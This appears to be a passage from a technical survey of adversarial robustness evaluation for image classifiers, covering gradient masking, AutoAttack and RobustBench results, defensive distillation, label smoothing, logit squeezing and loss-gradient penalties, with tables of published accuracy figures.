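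The individual distances give more information than a single accuracy figure, because the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures whose distance is greater than ε. The average distance can mislead. Suppose one network's distances for five pictures are 0 (already misclassified), 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. The average is 0.5, and the robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 40%. A second network with distances of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.2 has the same average but a robust accuracy of only 20% at that budget.

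DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, estimates these distances with linear approximations. For each wrong class k, let f = z_y − z_k be the correct class's logit minus class k's. If f were linear, the l2 distance to the boundary with class k would be |f| / ‖∇f‖₂. DeepFool finds the nearest boundary by this formula, moves the picture by −f · ∇f / ‖∇f‖₂², and repeats until the label changes. For a linear classifier one step is enough, and for classifier A above it gives the correct distance of 0.6.

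The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 treats the search as an optimisation problem. In its l2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, 0)

The first term keeps the perturbation short, and the second is positive until a wrong class scores as high as the correct one. If c is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The attack therefore searches over c, which makes it slower than DeepFool but usually gives shorter perturbations. Because both methods follow gradients, they can miss a nearer adversarial example, so the distance either one finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

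### Gradient masking

A defence can stop an attack by moving the decision boundary further from the image. It can also leave the boundary where it is and make the gradient useless for finding it, which is called gradient masking. Rounding the pixel values inside the network does this because the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Random operations make the gradient noisy, and very large logits make it vanish.

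Training can also mask gradients without any such component. Gomes followed the loss along the gradient direction and found that it rose quickly and stayed high in an undefended network, but rose slowly in a robust one. In a network with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply close to the original image and then fell again, so a single large step along the gradient overshot the region of high loss.

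Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed signs that a defence masks its gradients:

- A one-step attack finds more adversarial examples than an iterative attack with the same budget. The iterative attack is probably stuck at a poor local maximum.
- A black-box attack finds more than a white-box attack. Someone who knows the weights can run any black-box attack too, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
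- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has no limit. Such an attacker can turn every picture grey, so a surviving picture means that the attack failed.
- Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows, although a larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

Gomes also checks whether accuracy is far higher under a one-step attack than under a stronger one, which looks like the reverse of the first sign. This check catches catastrophic overfitting. Masking can occur without any of these signs, so a defence that shows none of them may still score well only because the attack was weak.

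Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, all presented as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks replaced operations that lack a useful derivative with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and averaged the gradient over many runs when operations were random (expectation over transformation). Defensive distillation had already been broken. It had seemed robust because its saturated probabilities left attacks with little gradient to use.

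Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence, but these tests could still overstate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) took thirteen published defences, most of them already evaluated with some adaptive attack, and circumvented them all with better adaptive attacks. An evaluator who also designed the defence has little reason to look for a better attack once one has failed.

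### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack makes the minimum test independent of who runs it, because *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) fixed all its settings in advance. Its four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the previous attacks failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

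**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** removes the need to hand-pick PGD's step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation budget, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 iterations. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved then. After halving, it resumes from the best perturbation found so far.

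**Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss** addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇zᵢ

If the network is certain of the correct class, p_y rounds to 1 and every other pᵢ to 0, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 200 is enough to cause this in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, although it changes no label. The DLR loss is unaffected by such scaling:

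DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The logits 2, 1, 0 and the logits 400, 200, 0 both give −0.5. A positive value means the label has changed. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes.

**FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, as DeepFool does, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. It uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.

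**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so it works even if the gradient is zero or points the wrong way. For up to 5,000 queries, it changes random square patches of the picture and keeps a change if the network's scores show that it helped.

Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or 0.031. "Reported" is the accuracy given in the paper that introduced the defence.

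| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Control of neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
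| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |

For the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. The level-set network has saturated outputs, so attacks using cross-entropy barely lower its accuracy, while those using the DLR loss halve it. Dividing this network's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective again. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the output jump as the picture changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, and Square Attack found the most. Jacobian adversarial regularisation trains the network's Jacobian to resemble natural pictures. With only FAB and Square Attack, that network would have looked the most robust in the table on average, although gradient attacks reduce its accuracy almost to zero.

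AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 networks. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. The exception was the locally linear network of Qin and colleagues, where AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used 180 restarts and far more compute. The loss function contributed more to these results than the adaptive step. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% on the networks trained for l-infinity, and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered this to 48.5%.

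The corrections were smaller under l2. For five CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 points, and the choice of loss made little difference. But all five were trained with some form of adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that weak l2 attacks are reliable for testing other defences.

### Masking measured across defences

Jacobian penalties shrink the gradients that attacks use, so they may cause gradient masking. Gomes tested this on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at three strengths λ. Gomes compared these networks with undefended and adversarially trained ones under FGSM, 25-step PGD, AutoAttack and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and all attacks in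 it had an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, catastrophic overfitting | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 0.64 |
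| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 0.45 |

The last column is the average cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same picture. A value near 1 means that the gradient at the picture points in roughly the same direction as the perturbation found by a longer search. Gomes also measured how much PGD changes direction between consecutive steps. Both quantities tracked the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy well and took much less computation than AutoAttack. Neither proves gradient masking by itself, since the ordinary network has the lowest similarity in the table even though it has no defence that could mask gradients.

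By these measures, the Jacobian penalty does not mask gradients. PGD is stronger than the black-box attack, accuracy under AutoAttack is at most three points lower than under PGD, and the similarity approaches that of the PGD-trained network. The penalty gives little robustness here. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 14 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 6, and the PGD-trained network has higher accuracy than the λ = 1 network on both. The figures come in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images and an uncertainty of several points, but that is too little to explain the gap between 10.0% and 27.5%.

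The choice of norm may explain part of the result. A penalty on squared entries matches an l2 attacker, but all of Gomes's tests used l-infinity budgets, so they give little evidence of how the same networks would do under l2 attacks.

Several attacks can give similar results and still overstate robustness. A model trained with adversarial interpolation, a variant of adversarial training, kept between 73% and 76% accuracy under FGSM, PGD and SPSA, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. An unlimited PGD attack, which should reduce accuracy to zero, left it at 4.0%.

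### Reading a robustness table

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises influential guidelines by Carlini and colleagues (2019), under which evaluators should adapt their attacks to the defence, use diverse attacks and verify that each has converged.

- **The norm.** On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.5 is standard under l2 but meaningless under l-infinity.
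- **The pixel scale.** On a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 moves a pixel by only 4 of its 255 levels. Many programs also divide CIFAR-10 pixels by their standard deviation, about 0.25, before the network receives them. A budget of 0.031 applied after that division is only about 2/255 on the original scale.
- **Whether the steps can reach the budget.** Ten l-infinity steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts at the clean picture never uses a budget of 8/255. Under l2, ten steps of length 0.04 cover at most 0.4. Reaching the budget is only a minimum, and accuracy should also stop falling when the evaluator adds steps or restarts.
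- **Which pictures count.** Gomes's network with λ = 1 classified 63.5% of the clean pictures correctly and 10.0% after AutoAttack. Counting only the pictures it got right before the attack turns 10.0% into about 16%. For average distances, leaving out misclassified pictures removes all the zeros.
- **The source of the perturbations.** Examples transferred from another network usually give a higher accuracy than white-box attacks. If they give a lower one, the white-box attack has failed.
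- **Whether the attack fits the defence.** A random network calls for gradients averaged over many runs, and a saturated one for a loss on the logits. An attack that ignores the defence's mechanism may measure only that mechanism.

### RobustBench and the limits of AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack budget is 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. On ImageNet, the l-infinity budget is 4/255. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that have generally nonzero gradients, produce deterministic output and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. In their experience, defences that break these rules mostly hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. Gradient penalties and softened labels change only the training, so networks trained with them can normally enter.

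Few defences without adversarial training have had much success. In 2021 the three leading CIFAR-10 entries kept between 64.6% and 66.6% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, and all three used adversarial training. Later defences scaled up this approach. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, describe a CIFAR-10 training run that used 300 million distinct images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They know of no strong baseline that avoids both adversarial training and purification, which cleans each image with a generative model before classification.

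In Croce and Hein's tests, a penalty on the curvature of the loss came closest to being an exception. It kept 38.5% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, compared with a reported 41.4%. The penalty compares the loss gradient at an image with the gradient after a short step in that gradient's direction, so the method is close to being one-step adversarial training.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are so strong that simple detectors can spot them, which makes the benchmark a poor guide to practical attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) objects that RobustBench lists no undefended networks, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy each defence gives up. Neither objection affects how RobustBench ranks defences within its stated perturbation budget.

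AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. The error seems small for the leading adversarially trained networks. A different attack lowered the accuracy of the top entry of 2021 only from 66.58% to 66.56%. For unusual defences, the error can be large. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts against the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.5% under standard AutoAttack on the full test set. Under the guidelines, attacks should be adapted to each defence, which a fixed set of attacks cannot be. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, still call AutoAttack the community standard, and RobustBench invites adaptive attacks as a supplement.

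The network of Habibi and colleagues shows why the supplement matters. Their classifier passes the picture through layers of coupled oscillators that start in random states, and it never trains on attacked pictures. They report 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and 86.8% on clean pictures. They used the version of AutoAttack for random networks, which averages each gradient over 20 runs. The 76.6% is not comparable with RobustBench scores, because the network is random.

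Square Attack left accuracy at 81.8%, which Habibi and colleagues take as a good sign because a gradient-free attack should be weaker than one that uses gradients. But PGD examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to their network left only 70.6%. The l2 results at a budget of 0.5 show the same pattern, with 82.1% accuracy under white-box PGD and 78.5% under transferred examples. The transferred examples were thus more effective than attacks with access to the network's weights, which is one of the signs of masking that Athalye and his co-authors listed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their main figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. By their own results, the network's l-infinity accuracy is at most 70.6%, and it could be lower if we count only the images that the network classifies correctly under both kinds of attack.

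## Defensive distillation and other softened outputs

Transferred adversarial examples had shown long before that a defence was masking its gradients. Defensive distillation makes the loss gradient vanish in ordinary floating-point arithmetic but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Label smoothing and logit squeezing also soften the outputs during training, but they leave the finished network with small logits, while distillation leaves it with very large ones, so attacks run into different difficulties.

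### Training on a teacher's probabilities

Researchers first used distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving the teacher and the student the same architecture. Their method divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

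pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The method has four steps.

1. Train the teacher on hard labels, which give the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
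2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training picture at the same temperature.
3. Train the student on these probabilities, again at the same temperature.
4. Set T to 1 and use the student to classify new pictures.

The defence costs about as much as training two ordinary networks, compared with about eight for seven-step PGD training.

Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect robustness. One is that soft labels carry information about how classes resemble each other. A badly written 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, while a hard label pushes the network towards complete confidence in 7. The other concerns the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels:

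∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ/T) · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ)

If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes all of these derivatives smaller. The student classifies at T = 1, so the factor 1/T no longer shrinks them during an attack. Papernot and colleagues argued that the weights would preserve the low sensitivity, but they called this an intuition that needed further analysis. They also pointed out that a perfectly trained student would reproduce its teacher, so any benefit depends on imperfect training.

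They tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount until the network returns a chosen wrong class. The attack could change at most 112 input values, which is a limit on the l0 norm, so the original tests covered neither l2 nor l-infinity. At T = 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM, which extended the claim to l-infinity.

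### Why the gradient vanishes

The argument from the derivatives depends on the logits staying fixed, but training at a high temperature changes them. To produce the same probabilities at T = 100 as at T = 1, a network needs logits 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Larger logits also have larger derivatives, which cancel the factor 1/T during training. Setting T back to 1 removes that factor but keeps the large logits.

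Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 500. At T = 100, the lead shrinks to 5, and the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%. At T = 1, its probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to 0 and the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs or direction, so a tiny gradient would not stop them. A zero gradient has no sign or direction, so FGSM returns the original picture.

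The original experiments already showed signs of this. The derivatives of the network distilled at T = 100 had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took the difference as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother. But they also found that confidence rose with temperature. At T = 20, the average confidence was 81.06%, counting misclassified pictures as zero, and the accuracy was 81.39%. The network's confidence was therefore close to 100% on nearly every picture it classified correctly, which is enough to make the derivatives tiny.

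Changing the temperature of a trained network cannot make it more robust, because rescaling the logits does not change the predicted labels. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) checked this with FGSM and PGD in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. They report in a footnote, without figures, that a network distilled at T = 100 appeared robust when they attacked it at T = 1 but was fragile when they attacked it at T = 100.

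Saturation can also make attacks fail on networks trained without any intended defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots whose outputs were often exactly 0 and 1 after training, which again gave zero gradients. A modified version of AutoAttack's DLR loss overcame the problem. The standard version needs a third logit, which a two-class network does not have. With three or more classes the standard loss is enough, so an evaluator who uses AutoAttack doesn't have to know the training temperature.

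### What distillation adds in each norm

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the attack from the original paper. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled MNIST network, the repaired attack produced the target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tailored the attack to distilled networks.

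*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced attacks for l0, l2 and l-infinity, including the l2 attack described earlier. All three use the logits, and they succeeded on every picture, whether or not the network was distilled. The table gives the average size of the perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The distilled networks used T = 100.

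| Data | Norm | Ordinary | Distilled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | l0 (pixels changed) | 13 | 15 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 1.8 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 distillation increased the distances to adversarial examples by about 80% under both l2 and l-infinity. The protection is still weak at the usual budgets of 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. If the attacker may choose the easiest wrong class, the average l2 distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.36 with distillation and 0.17 without it. Under l-infinity, the average distance to a random class is about 6/255 with distillation. Some images will lie further from the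 boundary than average, so these figures do not imply a robust accuracy of zero.

It is also unclear how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from distillation, because the comparison uses one network of each kind and distances can vary between training runs. The temperature does not seem to affect the distance. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average l2 distance, although the success rate of the original attack fell steeply as the temperature rose.

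FGSM, an l-infinity attack, still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The failure is weak evidence of robustness, because their version of FGSM aims at a chosen class in a single step. Even on ordinary networks, with a free choice of step size, it reached a random target for only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images.

An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradient. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network until the wrong class's logit exceeded all others by a set margin, then tested the resulting images on a second network. A margin of 20 was enough for nearly all the images to fool another ordinary network, while a distilled network required a margin of 40. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up by the defence's authors, acknowledges that attackers can evade the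 original method, including with transferred examples, and proposes a variant.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Label smoothing needs no teacher. It moves a fraction α of each label from the correct class to all N classes equally:

smoothed label = (1 − α) · hard label + α/N

With ten classes and α = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.82 and every other class gets 0.02. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these values, which requires the correct logit to lead by ln(0.82/0.02), or about 3.7. With α = 0.95, the best lead is only 0.42. With hard labels there is no best lead, because a larger one always lowers the loss. (One Fisher-information penalty, on the sum of the inverse probabilities, also discourages confident outputs, since equal probabilities minimise that sum.)

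Logit squeezing limits the logits directly by adding β‖z‖ to the loss, where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of squared logits in the training batch. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, together with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of two clean images. They reported that clean logit pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

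The strongest claim for these methods came from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, who proposed them as a replacement for adversarial training. Their argument starts from the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary with class k as DeepFool, but with the l1 norm, because the attack is limited in l-infinity:

distance ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

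Rescaling the logits doesn't change this ratio in either norm, so the gradients have to shrink by a larger factor than the logits. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect, and they hoped that squeezing the logits during training would shrink the gradients too.

With label smoothing alone (α = 0.2), a network kept 0% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added to the training pictures, accuracy was 76.8% with label smoothing and 11.8% without it, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. The suggested explanation is that the noise extends the effect of the smoothing to pictures near the training pictures, where the attacker operates. The noise does not depend on the network, so the method still avoids adversarial training.

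On CIFAR-10, combining logit squeezing with noise seemed to do better than adversarial training. A network trained this way had 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 92.7% on clean images, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Logit squeezing also took about a quarter of the computation, since it used 160,000 updates, while adversarial training used 80,000 updates that each needed eight gradient computations.

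Other results in the same paper suggest that 20-step PGD was too weak. One label-smoothed network kept 53.9% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss but only 40.7% when it used a loss on the logits. A logit-squeezed network kept 52.3% under the standard attack, 49.9% with nine random restarts and 40.9% with 1,000 steps. Shafahi and colleagues call the drop slight but acknowledge that adversarial training is more robust against such strong attacks.

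Their CIFAR-100 experiment has a similar problem. The accuracy of the best squeezed network fell from 37.1% under a seven-step attack to 26.0% under a 200-step attack, while that of the adversarially trained network fell only from 20.1% to 16.5%. The squeezed network was still more accurate, but the adversarially trained network had trained against only two PGD steps. Training the squeezed network took 28.8 hours, compared with 34.3 for the adversarially trained one, a much smaller saving than on CIFAR-10.

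### Stronger attacks on the logit penalties

A year earlier, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had more thoroughly tested the two methods of Kannan and colleagues that need no adversarial training. They trained the networks from scratch with Gaussian noise, then attacked them with PGD after tuning its step size and number of steps. The tuned attack used 200 steps and up to 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and up to 100 restarts on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where it was twice the usual size. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test pictures.

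| Data | Training | Clean | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | PGD adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
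| CIFAR-10 | PGD adversarial training | 65.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appears much more robust than adversarial training under the default attack, but is less robust under the strongest one. The loss of squeezed networks has many local maxima around each picture, so most runs of PGD stop before they find an adversarial example. Their gradients do not vanish as they do after distillation. For some MNIST pictures, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. The black-box attack SPSA also missed the problem, leaving the squeezed MNIST network at 54.1% accuracy.

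Mosbach and colleagues did not test the networks of Shafahi and colleagues, but their result probably applies to the MNIST ones. With the same nominal penalty and noise level, Shafahi and colleagues reported 72.4% under 40-step PGD, close to the 70.6% that later fell to 5.0%. Their CIFAR-10 networks are less comparable because they used a penalty coefficient of 10 instead of 0.25, more noise and a larger architecture. Those networks may therefore have some robustness under l-infinity, but 40.9% is only an upper bound, and a search over step sizes and restarts might lower it considerably.

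These experiments all used l-infinity budgets, so they don't settle the l2 case. The linear estimate rules out a benefit from smaller logits alone under l2, but it doesn't show how much combining them with noise would help.

Softened labels are now common within adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a typical version, which trains the network on attacked pictures to match both the hard label and a teacher's softened probabilities. This raises the best robust accuracy and reduces robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test pictures falls while training accuracy keeps improving. Researchers still lack a unified explanation of why it helps. The method also needs an attack at every update.

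## Penalising the gradient of the loss

A loss-gradient penalty acts directly on the gradient of the loss. At each update, the training algorithm measures how steeply the loss rises when the pixels of a clean picture change, and adds this steepness to the loss. Softened labels and small logits affect the gradient only indirectly, and a network can have both while its decision boundary stays close to the training pictures. For years, gradient penalties gave much less robustness than adversarial training. In 2024, one came close to matching adversarial training on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the network's activation functions mattered as much as the penalty.

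### Double backpropagation

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the method in 1991, long before researchers worried about adversarial examples. They wanted networks that make fewer errors on new data. With the squared l2 norm, the network minimises

L + λ‖g‖₂²

where g is the loss gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update takes four steps.

1. Run the network on a clean picture and compute the loss L.
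2. Run backpropagation from the loss to the pixels to get g, and record the operations.
3. Add λ‖g‖₂² to the loss.
4. Run backpropagation again, through the loss and the recorded operations, to get the derivative of the total with respect to the weights.

The last step gives the method its name, double backpropagation. It needs second derivatives because it computes how a change in each weight would change the gradient at each pixel.

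A network with one pixel x, one weight w and the loss ½(wx − y)² shows the effect of adding the penalty λg², where g = w(wx − y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. For w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, g is 2, and the derivative with respect to w is 1 for the loss and 12 for g². With λ = 0.1, the derivative of the penalised loss is 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2, so the update lowers the weight more than twice as fast as ordinary training would. At w = 1 the network fits the example perfectly, and the loss and g are both zero. The penalty then has no effect, although the output still changes as fast as the pixel does.

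### The first tests as a defence

Papernot and colleagues mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence in their paper on distillation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) later tested it in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, using the cross-entropy loss and the squared l2 norm of its gradient. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers, converted to greyscale) and on notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with defensive distillation at T = 50 and with one-step adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images at an l-infinity budget of 0.3.

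They ran FGSM against every network and tested all the others on the resulting images. The penalised networks were the most robust to images made against other networks, especially at large budgets. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in training. Distillation did no better than no defence, and often did worse. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled networks' FGSM gradients vanished, as in the earlier experiments. A targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, restored the gradients and revealed that the distilled networks were vulnerable.

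Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training. Their evidence supports this mainly for transferred examples. They chose λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM pictures and acknowledge that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. Pictures made against a penalised network also fooled all the other networks about equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against white-box attacks and most transferred ones, but even this combination failed on pictures made against a penalised network. The accuracy tests used one-step l-infinity attacks, so they did not measure the worst case under l-infinity, or any robustness under l2, the norm that the penalty matches.

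In one experiment, eleven people labelled altered digits with the digit they found most plausible. On MNIST, the attack changed a few pixels at a time until the network returned a chosen wrong digit. People agreed with the wrong digit for 16.4% of the pictures made against a penalised network, 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one and none of those made against a distilled one. On SVHN, with a repeated targeted attack, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. This suggests that an attacker sometimes has to change what the picture shows to fool a penalised network. However, the differences between penalised and ordinary networks were not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the experiment did not include adversarially trained networks.

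### Replacing the second derivative with a finite step

Double backpropagation becomes slow and memory-hungry in large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid it by estimating the slope from two values of the loss:

‖g‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

Here d is the gradient g scaled to length 1, and h is a small step. The algorithm computes d first and then treats it as a constant, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the right-hand side. For l-infinity attacks, d becomes sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values, and the formula estimates the squared l1 norm of g, divided by N.

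They also explain why the penalty squares the norm. Suppose the attacker has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation δ, but maximises the increase in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2δ₀), where a larger constant δ₀ discourages large perturbations less. If the loss is linear, the maximum is (δ₀/2) times the squared dual norm of g. Minimising the loss plus this maximum gives the squared penalty. If the loss curves upwards, the maximum is larger, by a factor that grows with the curvature.

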